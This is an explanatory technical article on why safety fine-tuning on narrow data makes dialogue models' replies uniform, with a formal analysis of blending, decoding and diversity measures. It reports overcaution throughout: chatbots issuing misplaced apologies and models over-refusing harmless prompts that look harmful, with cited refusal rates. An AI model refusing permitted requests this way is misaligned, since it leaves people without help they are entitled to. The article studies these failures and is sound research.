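# Keeping a dialogue model's replies varied when it is trained for safety on narrow data

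## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Safety fine-tuning takes a dialogue model that can already converse and trains it further on examples of how to reply when a conversation turns offensive. These examples are usually narrow safety data, a small collection in which every conversation is of one kind and the replies are all safe and much alike. A model trained only on such data tends to give the same few replies everywhere, such as an apology, whether or not they fit. The usual remedy is blending, which means also training the model on general dialogue data (ordinary conversation about topics such as pets, jobs and food) at the same time. Researchers at Facebook AI Research ran the central early experiments in 2020 and 2021, on chatbots that newer models have long since surpassed.

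Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021), in *SaFeRDialogues*, trained a chatbot to apologise when somebody objects to what it has just said, then chatted with it to look for failures. In one exchange, they brought up the history of voting rights and asked who had once been unable to vote. The bot answered that women could not vote until 1920. They replied "Oh that's so sexist!", meaning the old law. The bot apologised as if they had objected to its answer, saying "I'm sorry, I see it now", thanking them for the feedback and promising to reflect on it.

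According to the researchers, the model mistook a remark about the past for a remark about its own message. In a second test, the model had to continue a conversation as someone whose hairdresser could not fix their "ugly hair", and a small change in the other party's wording changed its reply. It agreed when the other party wrote "That's an awful thing that she said to you!" but apologised for giving offence when the other party wrote "That's an awful thing to say to another person!" Ung and colleagues deliberately searched for these failures and did not measure how often they occur in adversarial chat. The failures occurred even though the model's training had included ordinary conversation. The researchers expected training on the safety examples alone to produce an extreme excess of apologies, called over-apology below.

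### How a dialogue model learns to talk

The chatbots in these experiments are generative dialogue models. Given the conversation so far, such a model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token, adds it to the message, and repeats the process until the message is complete. A retrieval model instead picks a whole message from a collection written by people.

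Training uses pairs: a conversation x and the reply y that a person actually gave. For each pair the quantity to make small is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the t-th token of the human reply and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in that reply. L falls as the model gives the person's actual words a higher probability. Nothing in the formula separates a kind reply from a cruel one.

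The training comes in two stages. In pre-training, the model trains on a very large body of text, which for dialogue models has mostly been web discussion. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, used 1.5 billion Reddit comments, and the model learned to predict each one from the thread above it. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of text that shows behaviour the developers want. For this stage they used four sets of conversations by paid online workers, with about 460,000 messages in total. One of the sets, Blended Skill Talk (BST), mixes personality, knowledge and empathy. The resulting model is called BlenderBot, and most of the safety experiments that followed start from its version with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

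Dialogue models learn offensive replies from web conversations because people write them there. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, ran an automatic detector on human replies from Reddit, and it flagged 16.5% of them. It flagged 3.9% of replies in a set of conversations written by paid workers who were told not to use toxic language. In response to Reddit conversations, a model trained only on Reddit gave replies that the detector flagged 19.3% of the time. This fell to 10.0% after the model was fine-tuned on four cleaner datasets.

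A reply can do harm by agreeing with an insult as well as by being insulting itself. In the 2,000 annotated Reddit threads behind *Just Say No* (2021), 42% of human responses to toxic comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of responses to safe comments. DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit exchanges, learned the same tendency and was twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

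Deleting offensive material before training helps make replies safer, but generative models tend to copy from the conversation, so a hostile user can still supply offensive words for the model to repeat. Xu and colleagues add that a model that has not been trained on hostile messages has had no chance to learn how to answer them. Researchers are therefore interested in training examples that pair a bad message with a good reply. Lowering the rate of unsafe replies, by any method, is called detoxification.

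### Safety classifiers and canned replies

The detector in those measurements is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe. It is trained on messages that people have already labelled. Xu and colleagues started with roughly 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, then added about 8,000 offensive examples written for dialogue and 16,000 more that workers wrote to fool earlier classifiers.

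A classifier can also check the user's message and the bot's draft reply while the chatbot runs. If it flags either one, the system sends a canned reply instead of the draft. Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of canned reply: a noncommittal sentence that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", and a change of subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. If the classifier flags too much, it disrupts ordinary conversation, and any unsafe draft it misses reaches the user.

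Using a guard also means loading and running a second model, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can leave the guard out. Xu and colleagues therefore wanted the chatbot itself to produce safe replies, which requires training it on safety data.

### From probabilities to a reply

A trained model outputs only probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns them into a message, and the choice of procedure greatly affects how varied the replies are.

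Greedy search picks the most likely token at every step. Beam search keeps several unfinished replies (ten, in the chatbot that Xu and colleagues used), extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the ten that are most probable overall. This helps when a less likely first word leads to a more likely sentence. Suppose "I'm" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "That's" has 0.4, while the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "I'm" and 0.9 after "That's". Greedy search picks "I'm" and produces a reply with probability 0.15. Beam search with a beam of two keeps both first words and finds the reply starting with "That's", which has probability 0.36.

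Beam search is an approximate, non-random search for the single most probable reply. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, usually after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold p. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) states that searching for the most probable text suits translation or question answering, where the task constrains the output heavily, and that random sampling may suit work that needs creativity and diversity.

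The difference between beam search and sampling matters a great deal when a model favours the same reply to many different messages. For example, a model might receive a hundred different complaints and each time give the same stock apology a probability of 0.3 and every other reply at most 0.05. If beam search finds the most likely reply each time, it returns the apology a hundred times, while sampling returns it about thirty times.

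Measurements on general web text support the same conclusion. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), widening the beam did not increase the number of distinct three-token sequences in beam-search output, which stayed far below the human count. Roller and colleagues nevertheless had a reason to keep beam search for chat, because they found that its dullness came partly from short replies. When they forced every reply to run to at least 20 tokens, human judges reading conversations the model had held with itself preferred the result to unconstrained beam search by 83% to 17%. The safety experiments adopted this setting, so some of the sameness in their results may come from decoding rather than the training data. Ung and colleagues note that top-k or nucleus sampling could have given more varied replies.

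### Two sets of safety data

Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) is a dataset that Xu and colleagues built by paying people to converse naturally with a chatbot while goading it into saying something unsafe. The standard was fairly strict: a message was unsafe if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with a stranger one has just met online. Each conversation had 14 turns, and the human spoke first. After every bot message, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed how much of the population would agree: nearly nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels.

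At first, workers tended to try profanity, which existing classifiers catch easily. Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open-ended questions on sensitive subjects. Workers then wrote fewer unsafe messages, and the bots wrote more of them. The final dataset contains 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are labeled offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. Bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive human messages and to 12.9% of safe ones.

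Xu and colleagues used BAD mainly to train a better classifier, and it worked well for that. On 180 hostile conversations held out from training, human judges accepted 55.0% of the plain chatbot's replies. They accepted 94.4% when the new classifier was added to trigger a change of subject whenever it detected unsafe content. That is a strong result for a method that leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, and any attempt to train safety into the model should be compared with it.

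Changing the subject is a poor answer to a complaint, though. In one conversation that Ung and colleagues print, a speaker says that women belong in the kitchen and the other party objects that this is sexist. The guarded chatbot responded by offering to talk about backstroke. Without the guard, the same chatbot insisted, "It's not sexist. It's biological." People often defend themselves when criticised, and the models had learned to do the same from web text, which has many examples.

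SaFeRDialogues is their attempt to supply something better. Each example has six messages, and its construction went as follows.

1. The researchers took four consecutive messages from the training part of BAD, ending in one with the label unsafe. Either a bot or a human might have written it. They used 7,049 such excerpts.
2. A worker wrote a fifth message telling the other speaker that the last one was not acceptable. Three others checked that it did so.
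3. A different worker wrote the sixth message, under instructions to be polite, acknowledge the feedback without arguing, and steer the conversation somewhere friendlier.
4. Three more people judged whether that reply led to a more civil conversation, and it stayed if at least two said yes. Of 11,246 replies, 7,881 survived.

In one example, someone asks for ways to evade taxes and is told that this is illegal and not advisable. The worker's recovery is "That's true, I didn't think about it like that, I will reconsider this." It contains no apology, so the human replies vary more than their shared purpose might suggest.

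The set has 6,305 dialogues for training, 788 for tuning and 788 for testing, and no BAD excerpt appears in more than one part. Workers in the United States wrote all the text in English, and they did not always agree on what counts as an objection. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.213 among the checkers in step 2 and 0.446 among those in step 4. Ung and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the lopsided share of "not ok" labels and to differing ideas of a good objection.

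The way the dataset was built also helps explain the voting-rights exchange. The workers' objections most often named the offence, as in the paper's example, "That's so sexist". In all 7,881 dialogues, the fifth message objects to the fourth, and the sixth accepts the objection. The set therefore has no case in which the same words refer to something outside the conversation, so a model can fit it perfectly without learning to distinguish an objection to its own message from a comment about something else.

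### What success would look like

A safety context is a conversation where the taught reply belongs, such as one where someone has just objected to an insult. Any other conversation is an ordinary context. The aim is for the model to give fewer unsafe replies in safety contexts without becoming less interesting or losing response diversity in ordinary ones. Response diversity is how much a model's replies differ from one another. Both parts of this aim are necessary because, as Xu and colleagues observe, a bot that answers "I don't know how to respond" at every turn will not offend anyone, but people would not want to talk to it.

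In current assistants, the closest equivalent of the misplaced apology is over-refusal, which means rejecting a harmless request because it looks harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on one benchmark across 21 freely downloadable models, none of them among the newest. The newest models still give uniform answers too. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

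## Why training on narrow safe replies makes answers alike

Training on narrow safety data can make a model's replies more alike in three ways. In leakage, safe phrases spread into ordinary contexts, as when the chatbot apologised for a voting law it had only described. In collapse, the model rightly apologises in safety contexts but words the apology in the same few ways every time. In forgetting, the model loses subjects and styles that the safety data lack, such as small talk about hiking.

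A developer cannot tell from a falling diversity score whether the cause is leakage, forgetting or collapse, and the remedies differ. General dialogue data should reduce leakage and forgetting because it supplies ordinary replies to ordinary messages. It can do little about collapse because ordinary conversations contain few examples of other ways to answer a complaint.

### What the training loss rewards

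Blending adds together two losses, weighted by the safety share λ:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters. Each loss is the negative log probability of the human-written reply, averaged over one dataset. When λ is 1, the model is trained on safety data alone.

Some contexts could occur in either dataset. "That's terrible!" might be an objection to an insult or sympathy over a lost job. For such an ambiguous context x, let $p_{\text{safe}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ be the probabilities of drawing x from the safety data and from the general data. Let $q_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)$ and $q_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)$ be the frequencies with which reply y follows x in each. The part of the loss that concerns x is then

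$$-\sum_y w(y)\,\log p(y \mid x), \qquad w(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{safe}}(x)\, q_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{gen}}(x)\, q_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)$$

The model's probabilities p(y | x) must add up to 1. Moving a little probability from one reply to another keeps lowering the loss until the ratio w(y)/p(y | x) is the same for every reply. At the minimum, therefore, each reply's probability is proportional to its weight, which gives

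$$p^*(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, q_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\, q_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)$$

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{safe}}(x)}{\lambda\, p_{\text{safe}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

By Bayes' rule, π(x) is the probability that a training example with context x came from the safety data. An ideal learner gives the safety kind of reply with that probability.

Suppose "That's terrible!" is nine times as likely in the general data as in the safety data. With equal shares (λ = 0.5), π is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 9), or 10%. With λ = 0.9, it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 9), or 50%. With λ = 1, the general term is zero and the model apologises every time, even though most people who say "That's terrible!" don't want an apology. Adding a small amount of general data changes little, because π is still 92% at λ = 0.99.

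The share also moves every ambiguous context at once. Written as odds, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of an apology by nine, whether or not people want one. To make the model treat two contexts differently, a developer has to change the data so that the second ratio differs between them.

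### Why the ideal result is out of reach

λ matters in this calculation only because the context is ambiguous. If every context occurred in just one of the two datasets, π(x) would be 1 for safety contexts and 0 for ordinary ones at any λ strictly between 0 and 1. With unlimited capacity and enough training, a safety share of 1% and one of 99% would lead to the same model.

Real training meets none of these conditions. Almost every conversation a chatbot has is new to it, so it has to rely on cues learned from other conversations. "That's so sexist" is one such cue, and in SaFeRDialogues the next message always accepts the criticism. Missing text can also be a cue. Ung and colleagues removed the character descriptions from BST because the safety data had none, and their absence would have served as a cue.

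Developers also stop training well short of the optimum, partly because a model can memorise a few thousand examples over repeated passes. Until the model reaches the optimum, the dataset with the larger share accounts for more of the updates, so λ affects the result even where the contexts are easy to tell apart.

Finally, one set of parameters produces the replies to all contexts. A training step that makes an apology likelier after one message therefore changes the replies to other messages too. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, researchers at Huawei write this approximately as

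$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

The left side is the change in the probability of reply y to prompt x′ after a training step on prompt x with the same reply. K measures how much the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. The team computed K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes was high from the start and stayed high throughout safety training. Fine-tuning on refusals made refusals more likely but did not teach the model to tell the two groups apart.

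Their training data already combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Although safety data made up less than 5% of this mix, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B withstood more than 90% of harmful prompts but refused over 20% of the harmless prompts that resembled them. A low share of safety data does not prevent leakage if the general data contain few prompts like the ones at risk. At this share, the formula for π(x) gives a 20% chance of refusal for a prompt that is five times as likely in the safety data as in the general data.

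The evidence that leakage reaches plainly ordinary prompts is weaker. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the combined probability of a list of refusals rose to about 10% for "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" during the early and middle parts of training. This shows that leakage can reach such prompts, but a single example is little evidence of how often it does.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to wording in the safety data. Harmful requests also contain harmless phrases, and in training the model learns to associate both the harmful and the harmless phrases with refusal. This fits the voting-rights exchange, where the model responded to the word "sexist" with an apology although the user was condemning the old law.

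### How decoding enlarges the effect

Even an ideal learner can give monotonous replies if the program always searches for the most probable one. In the earlier example, beam search answered all hundred complaints with the same stock apology, which had a probability of 30%. If five of those users said they were frightened, and for them "I didn't mean to scare you" had a probability of 35% and the stock apology 20%, the hundred users would still see only two different sentences.

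Decoding can also turn slight leakage into complete leakage. In the ambiguous context with π(x) = 10%, if the stock apology makes up 30% of safety replies, its overall probability is 3%. Ordinary replies have a combined probability of 90%, but this is spread over thousands of wordings. If the most common wording makes up 2% of ordinary replies, its overall probability is 1.8%, so beam search returns the apology every time.

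In general, write a for the probability of the commonest wording among safety replies and b for that of the commonest among ordinary replies. If the two kinds have no wording in common, the apology wins whenever

$$\pi(x)\, a > \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\, b$$

If b were 5% in the example, the best ordinary reply would have a probability of 4.5% and the apology would never appear. The number of misplaced apologies can therefore jump as λ rises, and it can be far above or below π(x).

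The inequality also gives a reason to expect less leakage when the safety replies vary, because variety lowers a. In one experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced the single refusal sentence in the training data with 15 hand-written versions, in tones from formal to sympathetic, and left the explanation that came with each refusal unchanged. The resulting models complied with more harmless look-alikes than models trained on the single sentence, but with fewer than models trained on the explanation alone. Repeated wording thus accounts for part of the leakage, and the presence of any refusal statement seems to account for more.

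### Collapse within safety contexts

Ung and colleagues tested the blended version of BlenderBot on the 788 test conversations from SaFeRDialogues. Its five most common replies made up 85% of all its replies according to the paper's main text, or 82% according to a table caption. Before this training, the figure for BlenderBot was 4%. All five replies were apologies containing "I'm sorry, I", and some differed only in minor tokens. That phrase occurs in 2% of the human replies in the dataset, so the model's replies were far more uniform than the human replies it learned from.

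The experiment used beam search, which probably explains much of the gap, but the researchers did not repeat it with sampling. DialoGPT, which also used beam search, gave one of its five most common replies 60% of the time after the same kind of training. The model did distinguish between some situations. For example, it told a frightened user that it had not meant to scare them. Ung and colleagues offer this as a reason to prefer the trained model to a canned reply.

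Newer models show the same pattern in their refusals. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then counted how often each five-word opening appeared in the replies. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". The same models answered both sets, so a general lack of variety cannot explain the difference.

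To examine how a model learns such replies, they then trained models on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, using three kinds of target reply: one fixed refusal, one fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt, and replies written for each prompt. Models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also gave them in response to harmful prompts held out from training. Replies written for each prompt did not become a fixed output. The fixed refusal thus behaved much like an arbitrary string, since the model only has to detect that a prompt is harmful to produce the target reply.

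A further test compared how strongly each target would change the model, before any training on it. Using Llama-3-8B and four harmful prompts, the researchers computed the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make) for the model's output layer. Its size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation of the refusal and 7.3 for replies written for each prompt. So the fixed explanation, a longer template, did not have the same effect as answering the particular request. The test was small, with only four prompts and one layer, and Zhang and colleagues say that it cannot separate the effects of length, relevance to the prompt and closeness to the model's usual language.

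### A comparison of narrow and safe data

Narrow safety data differ from general conversation because their subject matter is narrow and their replies are safe. In *Learn What NOT to Learn*, Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023) proposed a contrastive loss, and the baselines they trained for it help to separate the effects of these two differences. The paper compares a small version of BlenderBot with two fine-tuned copies, one trained on all of BAD, including the unsafe messages, and the other on only the safe messages.

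| Model | Toxicity | Word diversity | Canned replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched BlenderBot-small | 3.13 | 23.3 | 10.17% |
| Tuned on all of BAD | 2.83 | 18.7 | 0.73% |
| Tuned on the safe part of BAD | 1.16 | 18.0 | 0.15% |

Toxicity comes from an automatic classifier, and lower is better. Word diversity counts the different words within each reply.

The copy tuned on all of BAD already showed nearly nine-tenths of the total fall in word diversity, but less than a sixth of the total fall in toxicity. This suggests, though Khalatbari and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, that most of the diversity loss came from the narrow domain rather than the removal of unsafe examples. If so, adding unsafe replies back would do little to restore variety, but adding other subjects might help a lot.

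The inference is tentative, partly because about a tenth of the untouched model's replies were canned sentences that change the subject, and Khalatbari and colleagues believe these raised its diversity score. But the canned replies are very unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the score is a plain average over replies, they would need about 68 different words each, against about 18 for the rest, to explain the fall between the first two rows, and a sentence or two offering a new topic is much shorter than that.

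The measure itself is a bigger problem, because it counts the different words in each reply separately. "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to offend you" contains eight different words. A model would score 8 whether it gave everybody this reply or gave each person a different reply with eight different words. Shorter replies also lower the score, even if their content is as varied as before.

Perplexity, which measures how hard text is to predict, was 14.8 for the untouched model's replies, 15.7 after training on all of BAD, and 8.0 after training on the safe part. Khalatbari and colleagues treat the drop as better fluency. But highly predictable text can also be repetitive, so removing the unsafe examples may have reduced variety in a way the word count didn't show.

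### Forgetting

When λ is 1, the loss has no term for contexts absent from the safety data, so nothing in the training preserves the model's old replies to them. Updates made for other contexts can gradually change those replies. Ung and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on SaFeRDialogues alone, so their work doesn't show how much general ability such a model would lose.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that the training method affects how much of its earlier ability a model loses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using two methods for each, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. In supervised fine-tuning, the method used in the dialogue experiments, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, it produces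 its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When both methods reached the same skill on the new task, supervised fine-tuning had damaged the model's earlier abilities more. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the unrelated benchmarks.

The amount of forgetting followed a quantity that needs only prompts from the new task:

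$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's reply probabilities $p_0$ and the fine-tuned model's $p$, averaged over prompts. It is zero if fine-tuning has not changed these probabilities. A curve based on $D$ accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small experiment with image classifiers.

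In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would move the classifier least from its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The choice of target answers therefore mattered more than the training method.

This suggests that stock safe replies could be especially damaging. In the gradient test above, Llama-3-8B's initial loss was 6.74 on the fixed refusal and 1.23 on replies written for each prompt, so the fixed refusal was much further from what the model would have written. Training on it should cause a larger shift and more forgetting. Neither team tested this, and Shenfeld and colleagues used no safety data.

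A refusal can also hide knowledge the model still has. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined cultural knowledge in 26 models, including versions of OLMo-32B saved at successive training stages. Over those stages, the model refused more often, but its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall. On sensitive questions, the average accuracy score rose from about 0.48 in base models to about 0.66 in the final ones. The researchers conclude that training suppressed answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

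Their evidence doesn't rule out some forgetting, because a model may refuse the questions it would now get wrong. Accuracy on the questions it does answer would then stay high even if it had lost some knowledge. A developer could check by prompting the model past its refusals and marking those answers too.

### Loss of variety from post-training in general

After pre-training, current models go through several more stages of training, together called post-training, mostly on data unrelated to safety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through these stages. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

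The Think and Instruct versions went through the same three stages with different data. In the first stage, fine-tuning, Think trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both versions then went through preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely, followed by reinforcement learning. Another group, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in diversity as percentages of the base model's diversity.

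| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Diversity fell more during supervised fine-tuning when the data was narrower. The Instruct model regained a median 40% of the diversity the Think model had lost in that stage. This is encouraging for blending because it suggests that broader data can partly reverse a collapse, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining a collapsed model may itself affect the result. Preference training later removed most of Instruct's advantage, so a developer who measures diversity only after supervised fine-tuning may overestimate how much of it users will see.

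On a story-writing task, Think's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is another reason to be careful with the word counts in the BlenderBot comparison. Some of the lost diversity was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, diversity still fell, but by only 38% as much on one programming task and 83% as much on a test of following instructions.

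These measurements concern repeated answers to one prompt, while Zhang and colleagues compared replies to different prompts. A model can give different answers to different harmless questions but the same answer each time a question is repeated, so the 1% figure for common openings does not contradict the losses in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues did not train a version without the safety examples, so their results do not show how much of the loss those examples caused.

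Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar repetition across 25 models. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and had a program score how similar each pair was in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The study did not compare models before and after safety training.

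Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They reproduced the high similarity, with an average of 0.805 across 15 newer models, but dispute its meaning. In the original data, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

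These results lack a human baseline. River metaphors appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers about time, but the metaphor is ancient and human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether changing the prompt could restore variety. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the answers more varied by their measures of similarity. Among answers that a model could sort by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot by themselves undo the loss, but the change they tested was switching off the model's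 written reasoning. Prompting therefore remains an easy option to try, though so far it has varied how models express their ideas more than it has increased the number of ideas.

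## Measuring variety and safety before and after training

A developer can tell what safety training has changed only by comparing the trained model with the original on the same conversations. The comparison needs separate samples of safety contexts and ordinary contexts, because an average over both hides any leakage of safety replies into ordinary contexts. Suppose one model apologises in 80% of safety contexts and 4% of ordinary ones, while another apologises in 42% of each. With equal numbers of the two contexts, both models apologise 42% of the time overall, even though only the first apologises mainly in safety contexts.

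In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) put examples of safe replies in a chatbot's prompt. They then tested it separately on about 1,000 messages meant to provoke unsafe replies and about 1,000 conversations about everyday social situations. A newly trained model could be tested in a similar way.

1. Before training, set aside several hundred conversations of each kind that training will not use. Take some of the ordinary ones from a dataset unrelated to the general training data. Otherwise the test may miss subjects that the model has forgotten.
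2. Collect a further sample of ordinary contexts that resemble safety contexts, such as a remark that an old voting law was sexist. Leakage is likeliest here, and a few such cases would disappear in a large ordinary sample.
3. Have the original model reply once to every conversation. For perhaps 50 conversations of each kind, have it reply 16 times. Record the decoding settings and any limits on length.
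4. After training, repeat step 3 with the same conversations and settings.
5. For each sample separately, compute the share of unsafe replies and the measures of variety below. Compute the measures of variety on human replies too, where the dataset has them.

Human replies are a useful baseline because people also repeat themselves when they answer a complaint. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a similarity threshold with no reference distribution is not a measurement. A small sample can also miss uncommon replies. If none of 100 ordinary replies contains an apology, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. If none of 1,000 does, the upper limit is 0.3%.

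### Five measures on ten replies

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to each of "What are you doing?", "what is your name" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know", a phrase that appeared in only 0.45% of the training sentences. To measure how varied a model's replies were, they counted the different words and word pairs across all of them.

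The following invented set shows how this and four other measures work. A chatbot has answered ten different ordinary messages.

| Reply | Times given |
|---|---|
| I'm sorry I said that | 4 |
| I'm sorry I hurt you | 2 |
| My dog loves the beach | 1 |
| We had soup for lunch | 1 |
| I play the piano badly | 1 |
| That film made me cry | 1 |

If "I'm" counts as one word, each reply has five words and four pairs of neighbouring words, so the set has 50 words and 40 pairs.

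**Distinct-n.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The measure is

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The set has 24 different words out of 50 and 22 different word pairs out of 40, so distinct-1 is 24/50 = 0.48 and distinct-2 is 22/40 = 0.55. *ReviewAgents* (2025) also divides by the number of pairs for distinct-2, but Li and colleagues divided both counts by the number of words, which would make distinct-2 equal to 22/50 = 0.44. Published values are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

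**Self-BLEU.** BLEU is a score from machine translation. It finds what fraction of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts, for each n up to some limit, and takes the geometric mean of these fractions, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it into a measure of diversity by using a model's other outputs as the references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(r_i,\ \text{all replies except } r_i\big)$$

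A lower Self-BLEU means more varied replies. In the example, each of the six apologies has an exact copy elsewhere in the set and scores 1. The other four replies share a few single words with the rest but no word pairs, so their fraction for pairs is 0 and their geometric mean is also 0. Self-BLEU is therefore 6/10 = 0.60, though software that smooths away zeros would give a somewhat higher figure.

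The share of the five most common replies is (4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/10 = 90%. The lowest possible share depends on the sample size. If every reply were different, it would be 50% for ten replies and 0.6% for 788.

**Effective number of replies.** If $p_j$ is the share of replies with wording j, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2} = \frac{1}{0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{1}{0.24} \approx 4.2$$

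The chatbot's replies are as concentrated as 4.2 equally common replies would be. Schaeffer and colleagues use another version, the exponential of the Shannon entropy, $\exp(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j)$, which gives more weight to rare replies and equals 5.0 here. They interpret it together with the share of the most common answer, because a value near two can mean either two equally common answers or one dominant answer with many rare ones.

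**Rate of a telltale word.** Six of the ten replies (60%) contain "sorry". Some ordinary messages call for the word, such as news of a lost job, so this rate should be compared with the rate in human replies to the same messages.

Computing several measures helps because they fail in different ways. If each of the six apologies ended in a different word that appeared nowhere else in the set, the effective number would rise from 4.2 to 10 and the top-five share would fall to 50%, wrongly suggesting that the problem had gone away. Self-BLEU on single words and pairs would fall only to 0.46, and the rate of "sorry" would still be 60%.

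None of the five measures detects when replies mean the same thing. Li and colleagues note that "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" differ only in wording. To account for such similarity, Karouzos and colleagues used the Vendi score, a type of effective number that counts replies for less when their meanings are similar. For two replies with similarity s, the score is the exponential of the entropy of the shares (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so two replies with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 replies. By this measure, 16 answers from Olmo 3 were equivalent to about 3.4 different ones before post-training and 1.8 after.

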